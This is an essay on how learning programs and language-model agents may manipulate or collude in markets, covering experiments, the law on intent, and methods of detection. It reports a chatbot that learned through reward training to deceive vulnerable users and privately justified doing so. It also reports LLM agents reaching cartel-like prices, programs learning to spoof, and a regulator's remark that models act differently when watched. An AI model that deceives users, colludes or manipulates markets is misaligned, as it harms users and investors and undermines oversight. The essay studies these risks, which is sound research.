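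All of these users were simulated. One language model wrote their backgrounds, and others rated the replies and wrote the users' answers when a conversation continued. For the version with 2% vulnerable users, the researchers asked for descriptions implying that those users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the result also held without that hint. The experiment shows that training can find and exploit even a rare weakness in the ratings, but not how many real people have that weakness.

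Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much, a cruder strategy than deceiving only selected users. The company said that an added training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, although it had made several changes at once.

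An anonymous order book offers few of the cues the chatbot used, but a program could still pick out participants by how they trade, as the JPMorgan desk did when it aimed false orders at other firms' algorithms.

### Language models that set prices

The Q-learning programs in the speculators' market took millions of periods or more to settle into uncompetitive trading. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models can reach uncompetitive prices within 300 periods. They had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms whose product cost $1.00 to make. Competing firms would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge $1.92. The instructions asked for the highest long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a program. In each period, each model received past prices,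 its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself.

Small differences in the instructions affected prices. One version repeated that profit came first, while the other pointed out that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Prices averaged $1.69 with the second version and were even higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly level. When the researchers reran the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the price averaged $1.79 and profits were 22% above the competitive level.

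Fish and colleagues attribute the high prices partly to a concern about price wars, which appeared in some of the models' notes. They also found that a model tended to lower its price after its rival did, which they read as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But the tendency was weak. Under the first version of the instructions, a 10-cent cut by the rival was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a firm in the same kind of market that cared only about its current profit would follow with a cut of 3 to 4 cents. The price records therefore don't show that either model was punishing the other.

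### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Tran and Yu ran a more direct test by copying a market in progress, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for a single period, and comparing its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. Agents that the researchers had told to punish did respond in these kinds of tests, so the method can detect punishment.

Of nine pricing agents built on language models and given no such instruction, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched the cut in full, but its prices looked like a cartel's in only two of eight sessions. Other models' high prices came from cruder habits. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, priced far above the monopoly level, but almost exactly at it when the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten. Rescaling the amounts doesn't change the best strategy, so the model probably tended to choose certain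 numbers.

The same researchers put language models into Kyle's market, where informed traders earn more if they all place small orders. GPT-5.5 traded at the competitive level. GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model, traded more cautiously than a cartel would, but it didn't respond when the researchers made its rival trade aggressively.

The clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model trained on its own trading profit against copies of itself. It learned to order a number of units equal to the asset value given in its instructions. In one market, this habit earned about 15% more than competition would, as much as a cartel could make. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone, so it was not cooperating with anyone.

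Other studies support the view that high prices are weak evidence of strategy:

- *Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran a small pilot of the same pricing game with GPT-6-Luna. By its definition, collusion formed in three of five markets. It usually ended when a fresh copy of the model replaced one of the firms, but only because the newcomers charged more than a monopolist would.
- Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a classic experiment from 1962 in which people traded toward a competitive price of $2.00. By the fifth round, the human traders' prices typically differed from it by 3.5%. The figure was 12% for GPT-5.4 mini, 16% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

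In that second experiment, GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers a cent at a time without closing the deal. They completed 3.5 trades in the last round instead of six, at an average price of $1.82. Prices below the competitive level can't be the result of collusion among sellers.

Communication may increase collusion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes simulated auctions by Agrawal and others in which language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other. But high prices are easy to keep in that market because, as *Sticky Collusion* points out, each seller has only one lot to sell per hour and so gains nothing by undercutting.

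### Bubbles among language-model traders

Groups of language models can also push prices away from an asset's value. Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in markets of 20 or 24 traders in *Dissecting AI Trading*. The share they traded paid 0.7 units per round on average, and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 units throughout, which the traders had enough information to calculate.

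On average, prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and then fell back, as they do in similar experiments with people. How far prices strayed from 14 depended heavily on the model. In markets of Llama 3.1 70B traders, the price was typically off by almost 11 units. Traders using DeepSeek V3 or the later Llama 3.3 70B kept it almost exactly at 14. In markets that mixed two models, traders using the steadier model sometimes dampened the bubble, but at other times they traded along with it.

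The language-model traders extrapolated from recent prices. Other things equal, a 10% rise in the latest round raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 6 percentage points, although the share's value never changed. The planning programs in Dou's experiments exploited the same behavior. A firm that let such a model trade might have more reason to worry about momentum ignition by others than by its own program.

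The traders also wrote down their plans, and Ouyang and Sui had another language model score them for 20 kinds of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. During bubbles, the score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to sell it to later buyers was 0.21 higher. Such a plan requires predicting what other traders will do, which is at least part of a model of minds. But it isn't manipulation, because each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash and so had little influence on the price. Like the small speculators in the model by De Long and colleagues, these traders expected others to buy but didn't cause them to.

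Instructions had a large effect on bubbles, which shrank when the researchers told every trader to focus on the share's value and grew when the instruction was to follow trends. Ouyang and Sui caution that their markets contained no people, and that the models' training data may have included accounts of similar experiments.

### Likelier, or only more precise?

Knowledge of how others think should make some schemes easier to find. A language model that has read about spoofing could produce the whole sequence of steps at once, without finding each one by chance. But this ability alone doesn't seem to lead to spoofing. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report that language-model market makers given legitimate tasks triggered no spoofing alerts.

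A model that only follows instructions also differs from the optimizers in earlier sections, because its profits don't change it. The argument that training rewards a program for causing reactions applies to a language model only if somebody trains it on the results. Williams and colleagues trained one this way, and the reward overcame its safety training within a few rounds. Safety training is therefore weak reassurance about a model that a firm later trains on trading profit.

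Tran and Yu's training experiments show that prior knowledge can also narrow the search. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to set prices against three kinds of rival:

| Rival in training | What the model learned | Does it punish a price cut? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup, close to the competitive price | No |
| A program that copies the model's last price | To keep its price high | No |
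| A program that undercuts | To match the cuts | Yes, in four of nine runs |

The best response to the undercutting program would have been a price war severe enough to deter it. The model never learned this because it hardly ever tried it. Tabular Q-learning, which tries every action, did find the price war, but slowly. When the researchers forced price wars into the language model's training, it learned to wage them, but in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like the ones where they had been forced. So a language model is probably quicker to find schemes that resemble what it already tends to do, but it may never find an unfamiliar one that a simpler program would find by trying every action many times.

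The evidence on precision is stronger, but most of it concerns models of behavior rather than minds. The adversary in the two-squares task became about three times as effective when its model fitted the target, and that model contained only choices and rewards. The chatbot that singled out 2% of users relied on what they revealed about their character. That is closer to modeling minds, but the chatbot could also have learned a direct link between certain phrases and good ratings.

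A model of traders' beliefs should matter most just after an announcement that changes how they interpret an order, but none of these experiments tests that case. Such a test would compare two programs that differ only in whether they represent beliefs. For routine reactions that recur thousands of times a day, a manipulator may need only a record of what people did last time.

### How far to trust written reasoning

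Unlike a Q-learning table, which contains no statement of its purpose, a language model writes plans. A plan to mislead other traders looks like the evidence of intent that the table lacks, but its value as evidence depends on whether the plan is related to the orders that follow.

Fish and colleagues tested this by changing the text. They returned to early points in their pricing experiment, replaced a model's plan with a new sentence, and let it choose a price again. The price rose by 3.9 cents on average when the sentence was about avoiding price wars, and fell by 3.8 cents when it was about undercutting the competitor. They also erased the model's other notes in both cases, which could have affected the prices but can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. The text therefore did influence the price, though each change was less than a tenth of the 45-cent gap between the competitive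 and monopoly levels.

In Ouyang and Sui's markets, language-model traders whose written plans leaned toward buying were about 20 percentage points more likely to be net buyers in the next round. This is useful evidence that what the models write is connected to what they do. Ouyang and Sui call the text a causal driver of the trades, but this result doesn't establish that, since a recent price rise could produce both an optimistic plan and an order to buy.

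Agents' notes can suggest a threat that doesn't exist. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. A concern can also affect prices without appearing in the notes. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues collected mention a price war. The inserted warning raised prices by 5.8 cents under the instructions that mentioned undercutting, but by only 2.0 cents under those that had already led to higher prices. The researchers take this as a sign that agents given the second set of instructions were avoiding price wars all along, mostly without writing about it.

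Training can also distort a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues let one of their trained chatbots reason in private before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Quite often it also wrote that it should deceive users for their own good. Their training had not rewarded or punished any private reasoning, so the distortion was a side effect of rewarding the answers. The reasoning usually expressed concern for the user alongside a plan to manipulate them, rather than malice.

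Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, distinguish two ways a model's written reasoning can be accurate. It can state the model's aim correctly, and it can give the reasons that determined the price. Across nine language models, neither kind of accuracy was associated with competitive behavior. The most collusive model openly stated its aim to cooperate but gave a misleading account of its reasons. The model with the most accurate account of its reasons still charged more than the competitive price.

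Asking a model in advance whether it would lead a seller to collude is even less informative. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this, and its answer was no. A merchant could rely on that answer in good faith and still end up charging uncompetitive prices.

A written plan is therefore good evidence of intent only when the conduct fits it. Suppose a trading model writes that a large bid will attract buyers, posts the bid, sells to them and cancels. The written forecast shows the foresight that Ashton's definition of intent requires. If the model stopped posting the bid whenever someone deleted the forecast from its notes, it would be hard to argue that the forecast had no effect on its trading. If a model posted the same orders but its notes mentioned only good service to clients, the notes would prove very little about its intent.

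## Legal rules on intent when no one intended the scheme

Most trading programs leave no written plans, so a court that needs to find intent has to look at the people who built and ran them. American manipulation law mostly requires scienter, a guilty state of mind that usually means intent or recklessness. The civil rules of the European Union and the United Kingdom depend mainly on what orders do to the market. A spoof that a program learned and nobody planned may therefore break UK rules without breaking American law.

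### The American rules

Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010 by amending the Commodity Exchange Act. The Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the ...". Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough to show this intent, and canceling an order in good faith is not spoofing. In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove that the trader broke the rule knowingly.

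This definition makes no reference to misleading anyone, so an order placed without an intent to cancel is not spoofing, however misleading it is. Learning programs might well arrive at orders of this kind. Some of the market makers in García Arenas's model post a large bid to tilt the book, but would also profit if somebody sold to them. A person who did the same would not be trying to avoid a trade, so the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though the extra size is there only for its effect on others.

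Other futures rules require only recklessness. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 bans manipulative and deceptive schemes carried out intentionally or recklessly. The 2010 amendments also ban trading that shows "intentional or reckless disregard for the orderly execution of transactions during the closing period", which covers banging the close. Courts usually define recklessness as conduct so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing.

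Securities law has no separate ban on spoofing, so the SEC relies on general provisions:

- Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act covers a series of transactions that moves a share's price or creates apparent activity "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others".
- Section 10(b) of the same Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 ban manipulative and deceptive devices. The Supreme Court requires scienter for both, and federal appeals courts accept recklessness.
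- Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act bans conduct that operates as a fraud on a purchaser. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1980, the SEC has needed to prove only negligence.

Section 17(a)(3) seems to be the best fit for a spoof that nobody planned, but it protects purchasers. Its wording suits a case where a program posts a large bid in order to sell, because the people misled are buying, but fits badly when the program posts a large offer in order to buy and misleads sellers. A court might also hesitate to find fraud where nobody meant to deceive.

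### Why courts look for intent

The same orders can be lawful or unlawful depending on the trader's intent. A trader who posts a large bid and cancels it two seconds later may have planned to cancel all along, or may have just read some bad news. The appeals court that upheld Michael Coscia's conviction relied on this difference when it rejected his argument that the spoofing ban was too vague. Traders place stop-loss orders and fill-or-kill orders (which trade at once or not at all) wanting them to trade if certain conditions are met, whereas a spoofer plans to cancel from the start.

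Benchmarks raise the same difficulty. The CFTC accused the Chicago trading firm DRW of manipulating the daily settlement price of a thinly traded interest-rate future in 2011. DRW held contracts that gained value when the price rose, and it had repeatedly posted bids in the minutes that determined the price. A federal judge ruled for DRW in 2018, holding that intent to affect a price is not enough without intent to make it artificial. The judge found that DRW thought the contract was underpriced, that anyone could have accepted its bids, and that the CFTC had not shown that the resulting price was artificial.

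### The European and British test

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since 2016, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The EU regulation's definition of manipulation includes any order or trade that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, any that holds a price at an abnormal or artificial level, and behavior that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. None of these parts mentions intent, but the part on spreading false information applies only to people who knew or ought to have known that it was false.

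Britain's Court of Appeal took a similar approach under an earlier law. In a 2010 case against the broker Winterflood Securities, it held that market abuse did not require a purpose of misleading the market. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that a price can be artificial even if it doesn't last, which matters for schemes that are over in seconds.

A trader can escape the EU test for orders by proving that they had legitimate reasons for the orders and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Regulators have formally accepted few practices, so this defense is narrow on paper.

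Intent still matters in some rules. The European Commission's list of examples describes layering as involving orders "with no intention to be executed". Germany fines people for manipulation only if they acted deliberately or with gross carelessness. EU countries need not make manipulation a crime unless it is serious and intentional. The British offense of creating a misleading impression requires intent to create that impression.

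Learned collusion mostly falls outside these rules. US and European competition law generally requires an agreement or other coordination between firms, and there is neither when programs trade too cautiously because of over-pruning. A European regulator might argue that their trading keeps prices at an artificial level, but this would be an unusual use of the regulation.

### What firms owe regardless of intent

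Firms also have duties that apply whether or not anyone meant to manipulate. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to maintain controls and supervision reasonably designed to manage financial and regulatory risks. The first penalty under the rule followed a malfunction at Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

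The controls that would have helped Knight might not stop spoofing that a trading algorithm has learned. Typical pre-trade checks flag orders that are too large, duplicated or badly priced. Every order in a spoof can pass these checks because the manipulation lies in the sequence of orders.

American supervision rules have another gap. The SEC can punish a broker that fails to supervise "another person" who breaks securities law. If a program isn't a person, and no employee had the required state of mind, there may be no violation that the broker failed to prevent. The CFTC's Regulation 166.3 avoids this problem because the agency can enforce the duty to supervise without proving any other violation. But it covers only registered firms, and some firms that trade their own money don't have to register. A 2015 CFTC proposal called Regulation AT would have extended registration and testing requirements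 to more of them. The agency withdrew it in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

EU rules are more specific. Firms must test a trading program before deploying or substantially updating it, and make sure it doesn't behave in unintended ways. They must also watch their own orders for signs of manipulation and be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once. The UK inherited much the same requirements.

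These testing rules are hard to apply to a program that keeps learning, because it changes after the test. If every change in its table of values counted as a substantial update, the firm would never finish testing, but if none did, the program could pass the test and learn to spoof a month later.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person". Because it includes the word "effect", the ban seems well suited to emergent manipulation. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended any harm.

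The other conditions make it a poor fit for price signals. The technique must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and the second option again requires purpose. It must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A buyer who pays a cent more per share has hardly suffered significant harm, and the buyer is often a program. A price run that wiped out small investors' savings would be a more plausible case, but the Market Abuse Regulation would be much easier for a regulator to use.

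### The same program under each set of rules

Suppose a firm trains a market-making program with the reward from García Arenas's model. The firm's staff test whether the program loses too much money or overloads the exchange, but not how it makes its profits. The program learns to spoof within weeks, and nobody at the firm notices.

Now suppose that the exchange writes to the firm about the pattern, and the head of trading reads the letter and leaves the program running. The firm's likely position under the main rules is as follows:

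| Rule | Liable if nobody knew? | Liable after the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban | Probably not | Arguably |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 and SEC Rule 10b-5 | Probably not | Probably, for recklessness |
| Securities Exchange Act, Section 9(a)(2) | Probably not | Arguably |
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(3) | Possibly, if the firm was careless | Probably |
| US duties on controls and supervision | Depends on the firm's checks and registration | Probably |
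| EU and UK civil ban on manipulation | Probably | Almost certainly |
| EU and UK testing duties | Probably | Almost certainly |
| EU and UK criminal law | No | Possibly |

The American answers in the middle column follow from the legal rule that a program can't have a guilty mind. A prosecutor therefore has to find a person at the firm who had one. According to *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Mizuta's study of a genetic algorithm, the legal scholar Gregory Scopino reached the same conclusion about programs whose builders didn't intend to manipulate. A program with a market model would meet Ashton's definition of intent, but no US court has to use that definition.

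After the warning, the head of trading knows that the program posts bids it will withdraw. A prosecutor would argue that leaving the program on amounts to deciding to place those bids. The defense would answer that the head of trading wanted the profit and had no intention about any particular order. That argument seems weak, since the profit depends on the bids being withdrawn, but a definition based on intent to cancel does not rule it out.

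Rules that depend on knowledge also give firms a reason not to test their programs for spoofing. A firm that finds spoofing must act or risk being found reckless, but it can truthfully plead ignorance if it never tests. Staying ignorant is easier when the firm buys its program from someone else. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important came from third parties, as 凤凰网 reports. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety.

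But ignorance is becoming a weaker excuse. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that collusion and other manipulation by trading models "might emerge without the human manager's intention or awareness". A firm that read this and still tested its models only for losses would have trouble calling the result unforeseeable. In its defense, it could cite Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook, who said research showed the likelihood to be small, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading*.

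How the firm trained the program should matter as well. A firm that used a simulator in which other traders react to the program's trades had more reason to look for manipulation than one that used only recorded prices, which don't respond to those trades.

### Proposals for closing the gap

Most reformers want the law to depend less on what someone was thinking. In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, the legal paper related to the benchmark experiment, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman favor defining manipulation by conduct and overseeing trading programs before they do damage. Gina-Gail Fletcher, in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), argues that current law doesn't deter manipulation by algorithms because it ties liability to a state of mind they cannot legally have. She would give more weight to the harm to the market.

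Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl make a related argument in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021). They are concerned with opacity as well as autonomy, because if nobody can explain why a program placed an order, causation becomes as hard to prove as intent. They also criticize European law, where an effects test settles whether manipulation took place but an authority still has to detect it, attribute it and choose a penalty that changes what firms do.

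Other proposals would apply before any harm occurs. Scopino argued in 2015 for oversight of programs that do the work of licensed human intermediaries in futures markets. Mizuta's paper suggests requiring builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets. A firm would then no longer benefit from not checking whether its program manipulates, because skipping the test would itself break a rule.

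In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), Yesha Yadav is more skeptical about liability of any kind. People program algorithms in advance for conditions they can't fully predict, so some errors are inevitable. In such cases, intent is often absent and negligence is hard to define. Strict liability, which requires no fault, would make firms pay for errors that reasonable care could not have prevented.

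A fine that the firm pays two years later never enters the learning program's table of values, so it can change the program's behavior only if the owner changes the program. In the earlier two-step example, the spoof was worth 0.47 ticks and honest selling 0.352. If the owner subtracted more than 0.118 ticks from the reward each time the program posted a misleading bid, honest selling would become the better plan. This calculation is simple because we know which bids are misleading in the example. In a real market, the owner would need a rule for recognizing them, and the program might learn to manipulate in ways the rule missed.

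### Would this punish ordinary market making?

The main objection to rules that don't require intent is that honest market makers cancel most of their orders. Suppose a market maker posts one bid and one offer in a share and replaces both whenever the price changes. If the price changes 2,000 times a day, it cancels about 4,000 orders. If another 200 trade, it has cancelled about 95% of its orders without misleading anyone. If it risked a fine for this, it would post fewer orders or widen its spread, and investors would pay more to trade.

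This is a strong objection to a rule against cancelling, but few people propose one. A conduct-based rule can describe a whole sequence, and American brokers have been subject to one since 2016. FINRA, the industry body that regulates them, bans a frequent pattern with four elements:

1. A trader posts several limit orders at different prices on one side of the market.
2. Supply or demand then changes.
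3. The trader posts orders on the other side, and they trade.
4. The trader cancels the original orders.

Intent is not one of the elements. The learner in the example would not match the pattern exactly if it posted a single large bid, but it would if it spread its bids over several prices.

An honest market maker could match it too. It may bid at several prices and, when its offer trades, withdraw the bids and repost them at new prices. Requiring that the pattern be frequent helps only a little, because market makers do this all day. A better safeguard would let the firm show that its orders were worth posting even if nobody reacted to them. An honest market maker could show that it earns the spread when its bids trade, but a firm running the learner could not justify a bid 15 times larger than the order it helped fill.

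EU law has used a test of false or misleading signals since its 2003 directive on market abuse, and market makers still do business there, which is mildly reassuring. But authorities have mostly chosen to bring cases against people who manipulated on purpose, so they have rarely applied the test to a program that nobody told to spoof.

Penalties can also depend on fault, even if the ban doesn't. A firm that didn't know about the manipulation could have to return the profits, compensate the people who lost money and retrain the program. Punitive fines could require carelessness, and prison could require intent. This answers much of Yadav's concern about unfairness, though an honest firm would still bear the cost of proving that its orders were legitimate.

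### What officials said in 2026

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made the clearest official admission of a gap on June 30, when she said in *Agents of change* (2026) that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She said that keeping a human in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic, and thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be necessary. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift after years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient.

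Breeden's suggestions for trading were more about design than blame. She said regulators could explore whether to build public policy goals into what agents maximize, and whether markets need kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. According to 信報's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, she also compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. The report adds that, for regulators, a human has to be responsible for the models. This is compatible with her doubts about a human in the loop, because a manager can be responsible for a program without approving each order.

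Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had already argued in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that if a firm chooses a complex model over a simple one and the difference causes a problem, "that difference is the manager's responsibility". He thought managers should already be using the rule book in training, at least implicitly, and should test whether a program values compliance itself or "just not getting caught". In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

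The committee published its own assessment on November 26. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in interacting groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited and wants safeguards to increase as agents become more independent. It also listed accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved when automated transactions go wrong, mainly with consumers' agents in mind. In the survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, so these questions already apply to more firms than the 2% that allow broad autonomy.

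ESMA, the EU's markets authority, had taken a position similar to Hall's in a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services. It said a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

In the United States, the most direct warnings have come from the Federal Reserve. Governor Michael Barr said in February 2025 that AI agents told to maximize profit might converge on "coordinated market manipulation", as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). On November 16, 2026, he warned about traders who rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

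The SEC and the CFTC are the main civil enforcers of American manipulation law. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, says his agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The AI may well find more suspicious orders, but to use the spoofing ban the agency would still have to prove that someone intended to cancel them.

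## Detecting manipulation that no one planned

Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia wanted a decoy, and Athena's employees wrote emails about "owning the game". Regulators still look for this kind of evidence, and Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies use AI to monitor communication as well as firms' exposures. But if a program learns to spoof and nobody notices, the firm's employees will sincerely describe an ordinary market-making program in their emails, code comments and stated aims. The evidence then has to come from the orders or from experiments on the program.

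### Looking for patterns in orders

Pattern surveillance scans order records for sequences that resemble known schemes. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) uses typical inputs: how fast the best prices are moving, the average size of recent trades and cancellations on each side, how quickly these arrive, and the time since the last event. It adds the prices and quantities at the five best levels of the book, because layering involves orders at several levels.

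Confirmed cases are scarce, so Lin and Yang inserted fake ones into Nasdaq records for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from January 2, 2015. Each fake had one genuine order and 10 to 15 planted orders on the other side, which disappeared within half a second of the genuine order trading. Their best detector caught 95% of the manipulated orders, and 40% of its alerts were correct. But the fakes made up 5% of the test orders, far more than one would expect in a real market. The figures imply that about 7.5% of honest orders also set off an alert.

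Even a much better detector has trouble when manipulation is rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10 million order sequences, of which 100 are manipulative. The detector catches 99% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

- true alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

Only about one alert in 1,000 is right. At ten minutes per alert, one analyst would need about eight years to check them all. For half the alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

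Requiring two detectors to agree removes fewer false alerts than it would if their errors were independent, because honest trading that triggers one detector often triggers another. With independent errors, two such detectors would leave 98 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Nandi and colleagues ran an honest, large market maker through 100 simulated sessions. A learned detector flagged 15 of them, and a simple ratio of orders and cancellations to trades flagged 22. At least one of the two flagged 23 sessions, so both flagged 14. With independent errors, the expected overlap would be about three.

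Grouping alerts by account is more promising, because a learning program repeats whatever is profitable. Suppose the 10 million sequences come from 1,000 accounts with 10,000 each, and one program produced all 100 manipulative ones from a single account. A typical honest account would get about 100 false alerts, give or take 10. The program's account would get about 198 alerts in all and stand out clearly. But an honest market maker whose habits gave it a false-alarm rate of 2% would stand out just as much.

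This also requires knowing who placed each order. Exchanges and regulators can find out, but public market data is anonymous. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) notes that snapshots of a market can't support a finding of spoofing against a particular participant, because that takes records of who placed, changed and cancelled each order. Researchers who use alerts from Nasdaq's SMARTS surveillance system face a similar limit. *Not All Family Firms Are Alike* (2026), which counts these alerts for individual companies, warns that they don't identify the trader and may reflect news or volatility.

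### A test on real enforcement dates

*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) used the dates on which SEBI alleges manipulation of Bank Nifty, the index in the Jane Street case, instead of fake cases. Its detector measures how fast an option's sensitivity to the index changes from minute to minute. A sudden push followed by a reversal produces two bursts of speed, which hourly averages would hide.

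They trained the detector on data from 2022, which included none of the days on SEBI's list, set its thresholds on 2023 data, and tested it on 209 trading days in 2024. It flagged 41 days, including all ten on the list. If SEBI is right, at least 24% of the alerts were correct, and possibly more, since nobody has shown that the other 31 days were free of manipulation. That figure is much weaker evidence that the detector works if Jane Street's account is right.

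Chen and Hybinette suggest that some of the 31 alerts may be undocumented manipulation, because the same features drove them. This is weak evidence because the detector has only three features, so the same ones will tend to drive its alerts whether or not anyone manipulated the market.

Pattern detectors perform worst on schemes with no distinctive shape. SEBI describes two of the ten test days as steady selling late in the session, aimed at the closing price, without a push and reversal. Five of the seven models that Chen and Hybinette tried missed one of those two days. Benchmark trades are especially hard to recognize because the purchases look ordinary to anyone who can't see the position that profits from them. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reports that AI could help track abuse across instruments and venues, which would at least give one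 detector data on both the purchases and the position.

Detectors are also based on past cases, in which people designed the manipulation. A program that searches by trial and error may find a form of manipulation that no analyst has labeled.

### Rerunning the market without reactions

A counterfactual test doesn't need a list of known schemes. It runs a program twice through the same simulated market. In the second run, other traders may still trade with the program's orders, but they don't change their own prices or orders because of them. The difference is the part of the profit that came from reactions:

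reaction profit = profit when others react − profit when they don't

In the earlier two-step example, the spoof was worth 0.47 ticks. If the large bid has no effect on buyers, the later offer fills with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the plan is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.09 ticks. The difference of 0.38 ticks is the reaction profit, about four-fifths of the total. Honest selling is worth 0.352 ticks in both cases.

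The table does the same for other examples from earlier sections. The last column removes all price impact, so even large trades do not move prices.

| Strategy | Normal market | Others don't react | No price impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step spoof | 0.47 ticks | 0.09 ticks | 0.09 ticks |
| Offering the share in both periods | 0.352 ticks | 0.352 ticks | 0.352 ticks |
| Selling to set off stop-loss orders | $300 | $0 | $0 |
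| Buying 10,000 shares to raise a closing price | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
| Buying 10,000 shares to keep them | −$2,500 | −$2,500 | $0 |

An ordinary market maker should pass the test, because it earns the spread when someone takes its quote, whether or not anyone changes their mind about the price. The test misses benchmark manipulation entirely, because it works even if nobody reacts to it.

Calculating each trader's result without any price impact identifies the benchmark trade as manipulation and distinguishes it from an honest purchase of the same size, because the manipulator would lose $45,000 and the honest buyer would save $2,500. But this test can't settle a dispute about a bank's purpose, since a bank that buys late only to avoid risk gains as much from its price impact as one that wants to move the fix.

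### Market makers gain from reactions too

Reaction profit separates manipulative from honest strategies less clearly in a richer market. Nandi and colleagues calculated it for several honest strategies in their simulator. A patient market maker gained about 10.7 tick-lots per session from other traders' reactions, more than any of the spoofing schedules selected by their searches did. A tick-lot is one price step on one lot of shares. The margin of error was wide, from 4.2 to 17.5, but reaction profit alone doesn't identify manipulation.

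A narrower test splits the value of a single order into what it earns by trading and what it earns by changing other traders' behavior. The large bid in the two-step example needs an explanation because it loses 0.1 ticks by trading and gains 0.38 from other traders' reactions. If a bid would also make money by trading, as in some of García Arenas's cases, one can test only the quantity above an ordinary size. Some honest orders will still look suspicious, because market makers lose money when better-informed traders take their quotes.

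The program has to stop learning during these reruns. Otherwise it would stop making large bids once they no longer worked, and the result would understate how much the original strategy depended on them. Letting it relearn from the start is a separate test that shows whether the behavior would arise without reactions. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* ran this test with all price impact removed. The program no longer learned a pump-and-dump pattern and instead bought when the price was below the asset's value.

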